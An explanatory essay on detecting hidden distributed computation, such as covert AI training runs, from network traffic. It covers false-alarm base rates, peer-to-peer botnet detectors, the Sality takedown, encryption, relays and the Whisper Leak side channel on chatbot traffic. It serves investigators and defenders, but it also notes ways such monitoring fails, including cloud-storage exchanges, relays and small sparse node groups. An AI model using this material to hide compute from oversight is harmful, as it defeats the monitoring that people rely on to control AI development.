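In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) argued that false alarms limit intrusion detectors more than missed attacks do. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce his example of a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At that rate, a detector that caught only 70% of them would still be right in 58% of its alarms. Improving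 the detection rate therefore helps little until the false-positive rate is extremely low.

In the search for 1,000 nodes, half the alarms would be correct if the false-positive rate were 0.00065%. BotFinder's rate in the laboratory was lower, at 0.0005%, but that was the rate per trace, meaning the sequence of contacts between two addresses. BotFinder's test at an ISP found about 30 long traces per machine. If each of the 100 million lines had 30, there would be about 15,000 false alarms. With BotFinder's 77% detection rate, about one alarm in 20 would be correct, which is much better than one in 1,540 but still means checking thousands of innocent households.

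A second kind of evidence can reduce the false alarms much further. The table assumes that each additional test detects 80% of the real nodes that reach it:

| Search | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector on all lines | 650 | 999,990 | 0.065% |
| Plus a second test with independent errors (1% false positives) | 520 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Plus a third such test | 416 | 100 | 81% |
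| Plus a second test that repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms | 520 | 200,000 | 0.3% |
| Traffic detector on 100,000 selected lines that include all the nodes | 650 | 990 | 40% |
| The same selection, but with 10% false positives | 650 | 9,900 | 6% |

A second test removes far fewer false alarms if many of them have causes that trigger both tests. For example, a house where somebody edits video and backs it up overnight may look suspicious in both its traffic and its electricity use.

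Repeating the same test is even less useful, because it removes alarms that arise by chance but probably not those caused by harmless programs that regularly look suspicious. *SweepSketch* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that spread a flood of traffic over many neighbouring addresses. On eight hours of harmless traffic, checks such as waiting for confirmation and ignoring repeats cut 1,164 raw alarms to 44. These fell into ten separate episodes, a rate of about 30 a day. All the alarms came from a single block of addresses with unusually busy but innocent traffic.

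Narrowing the search before running the detector raises the base rate. An INTELLECT-1 node uploaded at least 320 gigabytes a day, far more than most households, so an investigator could start with the heaviest uploaders. The table uses a hypothetical figure of 100,000 lines for this group. But these customers are likely to have servers, backup systems or video cameras, which makes them harder to distinguish from nodes than ordinary households are. The last row shows the effect if this raises the false-positive rate to 10%, which is about the share of servers that Disclosure flagged at the ISP. Selecting by volume would also exclude any computation that needs little communication.

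The investigator could also look for groups of flagged lines that connect to the same server. If false alarms were scattered at random over 1% of lines, a server with 50 customers would usually have one flagged customer or none. Thirty flagged customers would be very strong evidence that they had something in common, but that might be a brand of backup device that sets off the detector in every home. And if the nodes exchanged their updates through commercial cloud storage, as Covenant-72B's did, the flagged lines would not stand out among the storage company's other customers.

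## Peer-to-peer networks without a central controller

When thirty flagged customers all use one obscure server, an investigator can try to find out who runs it. In a peer-to-peer network, however, members pass messages to one another, so there may be no such server. Botnet operators turned to this design because police and security companies kept targeting their controllers, and a botnet that loses its only controller stops receiving orders.

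### What replaces the star

Each bot in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a list of some other members' addresses. It contacts them on a timer to check that they are still online, and commands spread from neighbour to neighbour. *SoK*, a survey of such botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, lists intervals that mostly lie between 30 seconds and 40 minutes. So the bots still beacon, but each contacts many partners, and no partner has to receive traffic from a large share of the bots.

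In flow records, a peer-to-peer network appears as a web of links instead of the star formed around a central controller. Each member has lasting links to many addresses in unrelated networks, and two members often share some contacts because they draw them from the same population. The graph is also well connected, so a message can reach any member in a few steps, and cutting a few links won't split the network. In one design, each of 10,000 members has ten outgoing links, and any member can reach any other in four steps, since 10⁴ = 10,000.

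Some of these botnets still use central servers for secondary tasks such as collecting stolen passwords. Rossow and colleagues note that shutting those servers down usually achieves little, because the operator can use the peer-to-peer network to direct the bots to new ones.

### BotGrep

*BotGrep*, by Nagaraja, Mittal, Borisov and colleagues, tried to find peer-to-peer networks using only records of who contacts whom. It did not use the timing, volume or content of the traffic.

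One detection method builds a graph that links any two machines that have exchanged traffic. It then simulates random walks, in which a walker starts on some machine and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen contact of the machine it is on. After enough steps, the number of walkers on a machine is proportional to its number of contacts, wherever the walkers started. A graph mixes fast if this takes few steps. Peer-to-peer networks mix fast because they are well connected, whereas the rest of the internet's contact graph is much less orderly and mixes more slowly.

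Suppose a graph has nine machines. Four peers, A to D, all contact one another. A server has four clients that contact nothing else, and A also visits the server. If 60 walkers start on each machine, a third of B's walkers move to A, a third to C and a third to D, while all of a client's walkers move to the server. The results are:

| Machine | Contacts | Walkers after one step | Per contact after one step | Per contact after two steps |
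|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 72 | 18 | 26.5 |
| B, C and D | 3 each | 55 each | 18.3 | 18.2 |
| Server | 5 | 255 | 51 | 13.2 |
| Clients | 1 each | 12 each | 12 | 51 |

In the long run every machine would have about 24.5 walkers per contact. After one step the peers are fairly close to that and have nearly identical values, while the server and its clients swing between extremes. By the second step, however, walkers from the server have moved into the peer group through A and raised its value.

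BotGrep does this calculation for the whole graph:

qₜ = qₜ₋₁ P

Here qₜ lists the probability that a walker is on each machine after t steps, and P gives the probability of moving from one machine to another (1/d for each contact of a machine with d contacts). The method divides each machine's probability by its number of contacts, dampens the extreme values that busy servers cause, and groups machines with similar results.

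Because of the leaks, a group that contains the peers usually contains other machines too. BotGrep therefore runs new walks inside the group, under a rule that doesn't favour machines with many contacts. It samples many subsets of the group, selecting more often those in which the walks' end points are spread evenly, and keeps the machines that appear in more than half of the samples. It repeats this until the remaining graph has no bottleneck, mixes almost as fast as theoretically possible, and consists of machines with similar numbers of contacts. The last condition excludes a popular server and its visitors.

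### Synthetic botnets in real traffic

Nagaraja and colleagues generated botnets and added their links to real contact graphs, so that they would know which machines were bots. One graph came from a day of Abilene's flow records. Addresses in those records were merged into blocks of 256 for privacy, so each "bot" in that graph was a small network rather than a single machine. The other graph came from a recording of traffic on backbone links that included 3.8 million addresses.

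In one run, the researchers hid 10,000 bots among Abilene's 104,426 address blocks. The first stage produced ten groups, and they continued with a group of 17,576. Three rounds of the second stage reduced it to 10,143, of which 9,905 (about 98%) were bots. The method therefore found 99% of the botnet.

The table gives averages for botnets of this design, with all their links visible and with 40% of the links removed:

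| Background | Bots | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Detection rate with 40% of links missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 100 | 98.0% | 0.00% | 97.0% |
| Abilene | 10,000 | 97.7% | 0.12% | 96.7% |
| Backbone | 1,000 | 98.2% | 0.00% | 97.3% |
| Backbone | 100,000 | 99.3% | 0.09% | 98.3% |

Three other designs gave similar results. The lowest detection rate was 91%, for 100 bots with missing links. The highest false-positive rate was 0.58%, for a design that was meant to be hard to detect but also broke down more easily when members dropped out.

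The number of false alarms seemed to depend on the size of the botnet, not the size of the surrounding network. When Nagaraja and colleagues enlarged the backbone graph to 30 million machines, the false-positive rate fell from 0.09% to 0.01%, so the number of false alarms stayed about the same. If that held on real networks, a graph method would largely avoid the base-rate problem of a detector that judges each line separately. But the larger graph was made of copies of the smaller one with some links swapped, so it contained no new kinds of innocent traffic that could have caused false alarms.

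The rates also depend on an investigator already knowing a few bots, for example from decoy machines set up to attract infections. Nagaraja and colleagues relied on this assumption to pick the group to examine. Without that knowledge, an investigator would have to examine all ten groups, and some might contain legitimate peer-to-peer networks.

Sampling may do less harm here than to detectors that look for a rhythm, because a single record is enough to establish a link. Nagaraja and colleagues replayed traffic from Storm, a real peer-to-peer botnet, and simulated a router that records one packet in 500. All the botnet's links appeared within 50 minutes. But if a provider keeps only one flow in 10,000, the link between two bots that make contact every 40 minutes would appear in the records about once every nine months.

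### Structure without purpose

BotGrep can find a peer-to-peer network but can't determine what it is for. Nagaraja and colleagues acknowledge that it also finds file-sharing networks. They suggest checking a sample of the flagged machines against lists of known spammers and attackers. In a large sample, even a slightly raised rate of misbehaviour would show that the network was probably a botnet. This check would probably miss a hidden computation.

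Zhuang and Chang (2017) make the same objection to BotGrep in *PeerHunter* and look instead at the contacts that machines share. Suppose machines A and B inside a company both contact the outside addresses 1 and 2, while machines C, D and E contact other addresses, and each pair of these three has at least one address in common. PeerHunter would draw a new graph that links A to B and links C, D and E to one another. The strength of a link is the number of contacts the two machines share divided by the number of distinct contacts the two have in total, like BotMiner's overlap between groups.

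If two bots have 40 contacts each and share 24 of them, their ratio of shared contacts to distinct contacts is 24/56, or 0.43. If two office computers have 50 contacts each and share only a search engine and a social network, the ratio is 2/98, or 0.02.

PeerHunter divides this graph into communities and looks for those whose members share many contacts spread across many different networks. Within these communities, it flags groups of at least three machines in which every pair has a ratio of 0.05 or more and every machine has contacts in at least 50 networks.

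Zhuang and Chang mixed the traffic of 13 Storm bots and three bots from another botnet, Waledac, into the traffic of 5,000 machines from a backbone recording. Across 80 mixtures with different background machines, their detector, PeerHunter, found every bot, and 97% of the machines it flagged were bots. The bots' recordings contained no visible malicious activity, so this result is better evidence about detecting hidden computation than results from detectors that look for spam or scanning. But the same 16 bots appeared in every mixture, so the 80 tests are much better evidence of how PeerHunter handles varied innocent traffic than of how it handles varied botnets.

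They also provide little evidence about large networks. Zhuang and Chang report roughly one false alarm per test, and the same rate would produce 20,000 among 100 million lines. The method compares every pair of machines, which took about 12 hours for 5,000 machines. Comparing blocks of 256 addresses instead of single addresses reduced this to less than 40 minutes. A hundred million lines would have 400 million times as many pairs as 5,000 machines.

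Unlike PeerHunter's test, the test in *PeerClean*, by Yan, Zheng and colleagues, deliberately included file sharing. It also included Skype, which at the time connected users directly. The researchers added 100 clients each of BitTorrent, eMule and Skype, plus 14 bots from three botnets, to a day of traffic from a campus network. PeerClean first selects machines with many failed connections, a common result of contacting peers that have gone offline. This left 1,097 machines, including all 314 added machines.

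PeerClean first groups these machines by the size and timing of their flows. This grouping alone was too coarse. The groups with bots from Kelihos, one of the three botnets, also contained 12 harmless machines on average. A classifier then examines each group's connections, including how many contacts its members share and whether their busiest links stay the same through the day.

Shared contacts alone identified 91.7% of the groups with bots, but almost a third of the alarms were wrong. One reason may be that two eMule users downloading the same file looked almost exactly like two bots. Using all the features together, PeerClean found every group with bots and wrongly flagged two of 545 harmless ones. A final check of individual machines identified 95.8% of the bots.

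Traffic statistics and shared contacts together can distinguish these botnets from file sharing, at least when the classifier was trained on the same botnets. Yan and colleagues trained it on the first half of the day and tested it on the second half, with the same 14 bots in both.

### What one provider sees

An internet service provider sees only the links that cross its own network. Suppose it serves 5% of a botnet's members and the links are random. At least one end belongs to a customer in 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of the links, so the provider can see those. Both ends belong to customers in only 0.25% of the links. The provider can therefore see almost every machine its infected customers contact, but not whether those outside machines also contact one another. The network then looks like a few dozen separate groups, each made up of one customer and its contacts, which leaves a random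 walk little structure to explore.

BotGrep's test with 40% of the links missing was much milder than this. Nagaraja and colleagues chose that figure because they estimated that 60% of the paths between Storm's bots crossed the largest backbone providers. They also estimated that 57% of Storm's links would be visible from the five networks with the most bots combined. Several providers would have to combine their records to get either level of coverage.

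Ruehrup, Urbano and colleagues (2013), in *Botnet detection revisited*, used two kinds of real traffic to test graph methods that a provider working alone could apply at its edge router. They concluded that the router's partial view limits general methods for finding communities, and that graphs of shared contacts had the most potential. This makes sense because an edge router can record each customer's outside contacts. The approach they favoured starts from one known bot and looks for other machines that share its contacts, so an investigator who had already found one node of a hidden computation could use it too.

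Shared contacts also become rarer as the network grows. If two bots each contact 500 members at random and 2,000 members are reachable, they share 125 on average, for a ratio of 0.14. With 10,000 reachable members, they share 25 on average and the ratio falls to 0.026, which is below PeerHunter's threshold. Real bots probably share more because they tend to contact the same reliable peers.

### Counting from the inside

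Security researchers can avoid the partial view by joining the network. They first have to work out the botnet's protocol, usually by reverse-engineering the malware. Joining goes beyond traffic analysis because the researchers send messages of their own.

One method is crawling. A crawler asks a known bot for its peer list, asks the machines on that list for theirs, and continues until it finds nothing new. The other uses a sensor, a machine that poses as a member and waits for bots to contact it. Rossow and colleagues crawled all eleven peer-to-peer botnets that were active in November 2012 and placed sensors in seven of them. They counted the addresses each method found in 24 hours:

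| Botnet | Crawler | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 95,809 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, largest of four networks | 350,436 | 443,039 |

The crawler misses most machines behind home routers and firewalls. These machines can open connections but can't receive them, so many botnets leave them off their peer lists. ZeroAccess does list them, so its two counts are closer. But a crawler can't contact them to confirm that they are bots, and some of the addresses it collects are wrong.

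A sensor misses bots that don't have its address in their peer lists. Rossow and colleagues introduced their sensors three weeks early so that the addresses could spread, but the Sality sensors still missed around a tenth of the addresses that the crawlers found. Sensors also provide little information about which bots are in contact with each other.

Both methods count addresses rather than machines. Zeus gives each bot a fixed identifier, and its sensor recorded only about 140,000 identifiers in a day, fewer than the number of addresses, because many machines changed address. Several bots behind one router share an address, so they count as one. The two Sality botnets together had just over a million addresses a day, and ZeroAccess had about 1.4 million.

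The survey also weakens BotGrep's results somewhat. Nagaraja and colleagues tested structured networks, in which a formula determines which machines link to each other. All the recent botnets in the survey were unstructured, with peer lists that grow through gossip. Such a graph may also mix fast, but it might fail BotGrep's test for similar numbers of contacts because the reachable minority of machines has far more links than the rest.

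One botnet in the survey, Miner, appeared in August 2011 and used its machines to mine Bitcoin, among other things. The security company Kaspersky counted about 38,000 directly reachable members. Hidden computing through a peer-to-peer network has therefore happened on a considerable scale, although mining is easy to divide among machines.

Researchers could enter these botnets because bots cannot reliably distinguish real members from false ones. A private project with a few hundred known nodes could keep a list of them and refuse all others. Investigators would then have to rely on what they could see from outside the network.

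### Sality

Sality first appeared in 2003 as a program that infects other program files, and adopted a peer-to-peer design in 2008. Its operator used it to install other malicious software, which sent spam, stole passwords and attacked websites. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the main payload of the last eight years replaced cryptocurrency addresses that victims had copied, so that their payments went to the operator.

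On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike, a security company, cut Sality's operator off from more than 15,000 infected machines in an operation with American and European authorities. Each Sality bot checked every 40 minutes whether the machines on its peer list were online, and it accepted any reachable machine that gave the right replies. CrowdStrike used these checks to remove the real peers from the lists and insert its own machines. It couldn't contact bots behind routers directly, so it waited for them to contact one of its machines and then cleared their lists. The authorities also took down web addresses from which the bots downloaded software.

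The operator couldn't easily fix the weakness. Sality spread by attaching itself to files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files and would have split the botnet.

The 15,000 machines were the remainder of a much larger network. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that the botnet had up to a million machines at its peak and more than 11 million addresses over its lifetime. The address count is so much higher at least partly because machines change address.

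The Sality botnet survived for 23 years because it had no central controller to seize, so knowing about it was not enough to stop it. Rossow and colleagues had measured it almost 14 years before the takedown and had found a way to corrupt its peer lists. They still called its design "extremely resilient to sinkholing", the kind of takeover that CrowdStrike later carried out, because they couldn't remove well-established peers from the lists of bots behind routers. Kapko (2026) reports in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that law enforcement had been working towards the takedown since 2017.

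A peer-to-peer design does not guarantee that a botnet will last, either. Miner lasted eight months, and researchers took over the first two versions of Kelihos in 2011 and 2012. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived botnets in the survey even though Rossow and colleagues considered it relatively easy to take over, so survival also depends on whether anybody tries.

The operation didn't remove the infections. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* notes that there were no arrests and that the operator might try to rebuild. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes an operation against a later version of Kelihos that did include the arrest of the man behind the botnet.

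A hidden training run might be easier to stop than Sality, because its nodes must stay in contact to make progress, while a bot can wait weeks for an order. But most owners of infected machines would welcome a warning from their provider, whereas the owners of a hidden project's nodes may be knowingly taking part.

### File sharing, blockchains and open training

File sharing produces a clear signature of coordination. Computers downloading the same file exchange pieces of it, share many contacts and form a well-connected graph. In a sense they also share the task of distributing the file. But they compute very little, so flagging them as a distributed computation would be a false alarm, as it would be for the networked thermometers.

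Blockchains are a more difficult case. The machines that keep copies of a cryptocurrency's records form a peer-to-peer network with lasting links, and traffic passes through it whenever a miner adds a block. A graph method would probably find this network, but most of the enormous amount of computing behind cryptocurrency happens elsewhere, on mining machines that communicate with their pools in a star pattern. The machines in the peer-to-peer network mostly repeat the same checks instead of dividing them. Since anyone can join a public blockchain, an investigator could at least crawl its network and exclude its members.

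AI training is hard to detect this way because it does a great deal of computing on very few nodes. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14, and its software regularly measured the connections between them. If every pair was in contact, 14 nodes formed a fully connected graph with 91 links, which mixes as fast as a graph can. BotGrep looks for fast-mixing graphs, but the smallest botnet in its tests had 100 members. PeerHunter would reject the nodes because it requires contacts in 50 networks, and each node had at most 13 training partners. It also needs at least three members on the monitored network, and INTELLECT-1's nodes were spread over three continents.

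An investigator could adapt the methods by counting only links that repeatedly carry gigabytes in both directions. BotGrep treats a link that carried one packet the same as one that carried a whole model. A graph of only heavy links would be far sparser, and 14 machines that all exchanged gigabytes with each other every 45 minutes should stand out. The provider would still need to see enough of those links. Covenant-72B would have had no such links because it kept its updates in cloud storage.

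## What encryption and relays hide and what stays visible

The nodes of a hidden project would almost certainly encrypt what they send one another. More than 93% of web pages loaded in Chrome in October 2024 used encryption, according to Google figures cited in *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025). Encryption can be much less common in other software. For example, most of the mining connections that MineShark found were unencrypted.

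Flow records don't include the content of traffic, so encryption removes nothing from them. But investigators often need more than flow records to confirm a suspicion, and encryption can make their other methods useless. BotSniffer, for example, reads chat messages, MineShark searches packets for mining keywords, and many whitelists rely on website names.

### What each protocol hides

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web connections, starts with a handshake in which the two machines agree on keys. In older versions, the server sent its certificate, which names the website, unencrypted. TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the certificate and most of the rest of the handshake, but the client's opening message, the Client Hello, normally remains readable. It includes the name of the requested site because one server may host many sites and needs the name to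 choose which certificate to send.

A computer usually looks up a site's address in the Domain Name System (DNS) before it connects. Traditional DNS sends the query in plain text, so anyone on the path can read the site's name. Encrypted DNS hides the query from everyone except the operator of the DNS server.

QUIC is a newer protocol for delivering data that many websites use instead of TCP, and it has TLS 1.3 built in. TCP leaves its sequence numbers and acknowledgements readable, so a watcher can work out which data was lost and resent. QUIC encrypts this information, but it doesn't by itself hide the site's name. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) uses a month of QUIC traffic from a national research backbone, in which the dataset's publishers had labelled each flow by the name in its handshake.

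Encrypted Client Hello also encrypts the site's name, but only if both the browser and the website support it.

| Protection | What a watcher loses | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Content and the server's certificate | Name of the requested site |
| Encrypted DNS | Names in address lookups | Contact with the DNS server |
| QUIC | Sequence numbers and acknowledgements | Name of the requested site |
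| Encrypted Client Hello | Name of the requested site | Usually the name of the hosting company |
| All four together | All of the above | Addresses, ports, sizes, timing and direction |

Even with all four in use, a router can fill in every field of a flow record. The recorded sizes are also close to those of the original data, because encryption adds only a small constant to each block. TLS adds about 22 bytes to a block of up to 16,384 bytes, so one of INTELLECT-1's 10-gigabyte updates would grow by about 13 megabytes, or 0.13%.

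When the site's name is hidden, the server's address can reveal much of the same information. Sharma and colleagues sorted the QUIC flows into 18 kinds of service, such as streaming, using one piece of information at a time. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category. The site's name gave 0.97, as expected, since the labels came from it. The server's address gave 0.77, and the company whose network the server was on gave only 0.16. But the address helped only with servers already in the training data. The score fell to 0.03 for new servers, and the coordinator of a hidden project would probably be new.

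### Message lengths as a fingerprint

Botnet operators began encrypting their control traffic long before most websites did. Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann, in *CoCoSpot*, tried to recognise this traffic by the lengths of its messages. They defined a message as everything one side sends before the other side replies. Many bots open each connection with a fixed exchange, so the first few lengths are similar every time. These are the lengths, in bytes, of the first eight messages in three connections from two botnets:

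| Botnet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virut | 68 | 588 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Virut | 67 | 260 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Palevo | 21 | 21 | 30 | 197 | 32 | 10 | 23 | 10 |

CoCoSpot compares two such sequences, a and b, by averaging the relative differences over k messages:

D = (1/k) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

The two Virut connections differ by 0.07, nearly all of it from the second message. The second Virut connection and the Palevo connection differ by 0.57. CoCoSpot groups similar connections from known botnets and calculates an average sequence for each group, giving more weight to positions where the length hardly varies. It assigns a new connection to the nearest group, unless the connection is farther from the average than any of the group's members.

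Dietrich and colleagues ran malware in a laboratory in 2010 and 2011 and collected control traffic from 43 botnets. They tested the CoCoSpot method on 34 of them, using more than 87,000 control connections and about 1.3 million other connections. According to the abstract, CoCoSpot recognised over 88% of the control connections, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

The detailed results are less favourable. In them, 88% is the share of botnets whose fingerprints had a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The detection rate was above 95.6% for more than half of the botnets but below 50% for seven. One botnet, Cycbot, had a false-positive rate of 1.93%, or about 24,600 innocent connections. Some of its training examples were error messages from broken servers, which look the same whoever receives them. Using all the fingerprints at once would include Cycbot's false alarms, so the combined false-positive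 rate must have been at least 1.93%.

Even the innocent connections in this test came from malware, which does more than contact its controller. Nobody was browsing or making video calls on those machines, so the false-positive rate on an ordinary network could be quite different.

CoCoSpot also relies partly on content. For botnets that use HTTP, the basic web protocol, it measures the body of each message separately from the headers and counts the distinct characters in part of the web address. TLS would hide both. Of the 21 well-known botnets that Dietrich and colleagues list, ten used HTTP.

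The most relevant botnet on that list for hidden computation is Miner, which mined Bitcoin. Its message lengths were among the most consistent. Training software probably also begins its connections with a fixed exchange, which could serve as a fingerprint if an investigator had a copy of the software to run. Flow records wouldn't be enough to recognise the exchange, since they give the total size of a flow and not the lengths of its messages.

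### Guessing the topic of a conversation

Sizes and timing can also reveal something about the content. A chatbot generates its answer one token at a time and usually sends each token, or a few together, as soon as they are ready. Encryption hides the words but not the lengths of the pieces or the pauses between them.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a watcher could use the sizes and timing of encrypted answers to find people asking language models about a particular topic. They asked each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated questions once each. They trained classifiers on this data and held out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

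The measure was roughly the average precision over all possible detection rates, so a perfect classifier scores 100% and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Sizes were usually more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% using only sizes and 64% using only timing. The best classifiers scored lower on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

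McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for the same 17 models, a watcher could find 20% of the conversations about the target topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic.

This projection is fragile because each test apparently included only about 2,300 unrelated questions. For several models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the detection rate rises to 50%, exactly the drop that one false alarm among 2,300 questions would cause. Even with no false alarms in a test of this size, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.13%. At that rate, and with 20% detection, only about 1.5% of the alarms would be right. Microsoft also cautions in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its blog post about the research, that the amount and variety of the test data limit these estimates.

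The basic finding is still convincing, and Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) separately showed that techniques for speeding up language models make packet size and timing depend on what the user wrote. Microsoft reports that it, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI have since added protections. In one test, the protection lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which McDonald and Bar Or think is probably enough to remove the practical risk for now.

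An observer who can sometimes identify the topic of an encrypted conversation should find it easier to tell a model update from a phone call, because those differ far more in size and timing than conversations on different topics do. It is harder to tell a model update from another large, regular transfer, such as a backup, and Whisper Leak provides no evidence on whether an observer could do so.

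### How flawed tests inflated accuracy

Researchers have reported accuracies well above 90% for many classifiers of encrypted traffic. Several re-examinations have found that much of this accuracy came from the design of the tests.

*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) re-tested classifiers whose designs came from language and image models. One task was to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from. The usual procedure was to shuffle all the packets before splitting them into training and test sets, so packets from the same connection ended up in both. Each TCP connection starts counting its data from a random number, so its packets have similar sequence numbers. A classifier could therefore match a test packet to a connection in the training set and give the answer it had learned for that connection. This wouldn't work in practice, because the training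 set would contain no labelled packets from a new connection.

When Zhao and colleagues kept all packets from a connection in the same set, either training or test, the accuracy of ET-BERT, a well-known classifier, fell from 97.4% to 28.0%. They confirmed the cause by returning to the original procedure and scrambling only the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets, which reduced accuracy to 19.5%.

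Wickramasinghe and colleagues examined four popular collections of test traffic from before 2018 and found that between 70% and 99% of the connections were unencrypted, so a classifier tested on them could have relied on unencrypted content.

They also tested whether classifiers can find patterns in properly encrypted data, as some researchers had claimed. They removed everything but the encrypted content and had ET-BERT and another classifier, YaTC, sort it into ten classes. ET-BERT was right 12% of the time, barely better than guessing, and YaTC 30%. They then overwrote every encrypted byte with the same value, so that only the length remained. ET-BERT stayed at 12% and YaTC improved to 39%, so the encrypted bytes had helped neither classifier.

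Sharma and colleagues found a different flaw in a collection of 5G phone traffic, where each recording contains a single app. A classifier that recognises the recording can name the type of app without knowing anything about how such apps behave. Simply looking up which recording a flow came from gave a macro-F1 score of 0.98. The table compares scores before and after these corrections:

| Source | Classifier and task | Before | After | Correction |
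|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ET-BERT, 120 websites | 97.4% | 28.0% | Keep each connection in one set |
| Zhao and colleagues | YaTC, 120 websites | 98.2% | 36.6% | Keep each connection in one set |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | ET-BERT, 10 classes | 91% | 59% | Scramble misleading header fields and site names |
| Wickramasinghe and colleagues | YaTC, 10 classes | 93% | 68% | Scramble misleading header fields and site names |
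| Sharma and colleagues | Their own model, 6 types of phone app | 0.99 | 0.57 | Keep each recording in one set |
| Sharma and colleagues | Their own model, 18 types of QUIC service | 0.78 | 0.59 | Test only on new servers |

The last two rows are macro-F1 scores and the others are accuracies. Keeping recordings apart made no difference to the QUIC scores, which depended instead on whether the classifier had seen the server before. No single correction therefore makes every test fair. In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues propose to find such flaws automatically by comparing how a classifier behaves on its training data and on a separate collection.

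These corrections weaken claims about encrypted content much more than they weaken the use of sizes and timing. One of the classifiers that Zhao and colleagues re-tested, netFound, uses packet sizes and the time between packets. It identified the website correctly for 90.8% of whole connections even with properly separated data. A score of 0.59 for 18 types of service on new servers is also far better than guessing.

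Elaborate models may not be necessary either. In the QUIC test, a standard method using only the sizes of the first 20 packets scored 0.79, slightly higher than the neural network. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) argues that techniques from language and image processing may be a poor fit for network traffic.

Two other results from Sharma and colleagues are more worrying for an investigator. A model trained on one of their two networks scored only 0.25 to 0.29 on the other, with three categories. Five labelled examples per category raised this to 0.68 in one direction, but an investigator may have no confirmed examples of hidden computation. Classifiers also often mistook unfamiliar apps for known ones. With the threshold set to accept 95% of flows from known apps, even the best method accepted about a third of the flows from unknown ones.

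CoCoSpot and Whisper Leak don't use sequence numbers, so the flaw in the website tests doesn't affect them. But CoCoSpot may have done better in its test because some of the servers also appeared in its training data. Dietrich and colleagues removed the training connections from the test, but apparently not other connections to the same controllers.

### Hiding who communicates with whom

Since routers need readable addresses, hiding who communicates with whom requires a third machine in between. A relay receives traffic from one machine and sends it on under its own address. One example is a virtual private network (VPN), which many companies and private users have. A watcher on the sender's side sees a connection to the relay, and a watcher on the far side sees a connection from the relay, so neither has a flow record that contains both ends. Covenant-72B's cloud storage had the same effect,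 although its developers worked openly.

A relay doesn't necessarily hide packet sizes or the gaps between packets. *Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints* (2026) notes that both remain observable when a VPN adds another layer of encryption.

A residential proxy network uses home internet connections as relays, so its customers' traffic appears to come from ordinary households. In July 2026 the FBI and Google disrupted NetNut, one of the largest commercial networks of this kind. Poireault (2026) reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that NetNut had turned more than two million consumer devices into relays. Many were cheap smart TVs and streaming boxes with hidden software, and independent reviewers found that the owners had received no clear notice. Google counted at least 316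 groups of attackers using the network in a single week in June.

Networks like NetNut make flow records misleading as well as incomplete. An investigator who traced a suspicious connection to a household might find only a family with a streaming box. This could happen even if the detector had correctly recognised the traffic, so investigators would wrongly suspect people more often than the detector misidentified traffic.

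A relay network still has to control its own devices, which exposes it just as it does a botnet. Security researchers were already tracking NetNut's devices as a botnet called Popa. Poireault reports that the operation against NetNut seized hundreds of domains and that Google disabled the accounts NetNut had used for command and control.

Relays are also much better suited to small messages than to AI training. A relay for one INTELLECT-1 node would have to receive at least 30 Mbit/s from each side and forward both streams, for a total of at least 60 Mbit/s each way. That would fill a typical consumer's upload capacity all day. The household would probably notice, and its provider could see the volume. By contrast, a smart TV could relay the 200-byte daily report of a machine searching for an encryption key without any visible effect.

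Somebody with records from both sides of a relay can try to match them. Suppose a large transfer enters the relay every 45 minutes and another leaves it within the same minute. If the second transfer were unrelated and equally likely to start in any minute of the round, the chance of one match would be 1 in 45, and the chance of five in a row would be about 1 in 185 million. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, so it doesn't rule out an unrelated program with the same 45-minute schedule. Matching is harder when the relay carries many customers' traffic. The watcher also needs both sets of records, which may belong to different companies in different countries.

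### The square-root law

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2013) also proved a theoretical limit on what any watcher can detect on radio-like channels, in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. Under their square-root law, a sender can transmit about √n bits to a receiver over n uses of a noisy channel while keeping a watcher's chance of noticing as low as the sender likes. If the sender transmits substantially more, either the watcher detects it almost certainly as n grows, or the receiver can't read the message reliably.

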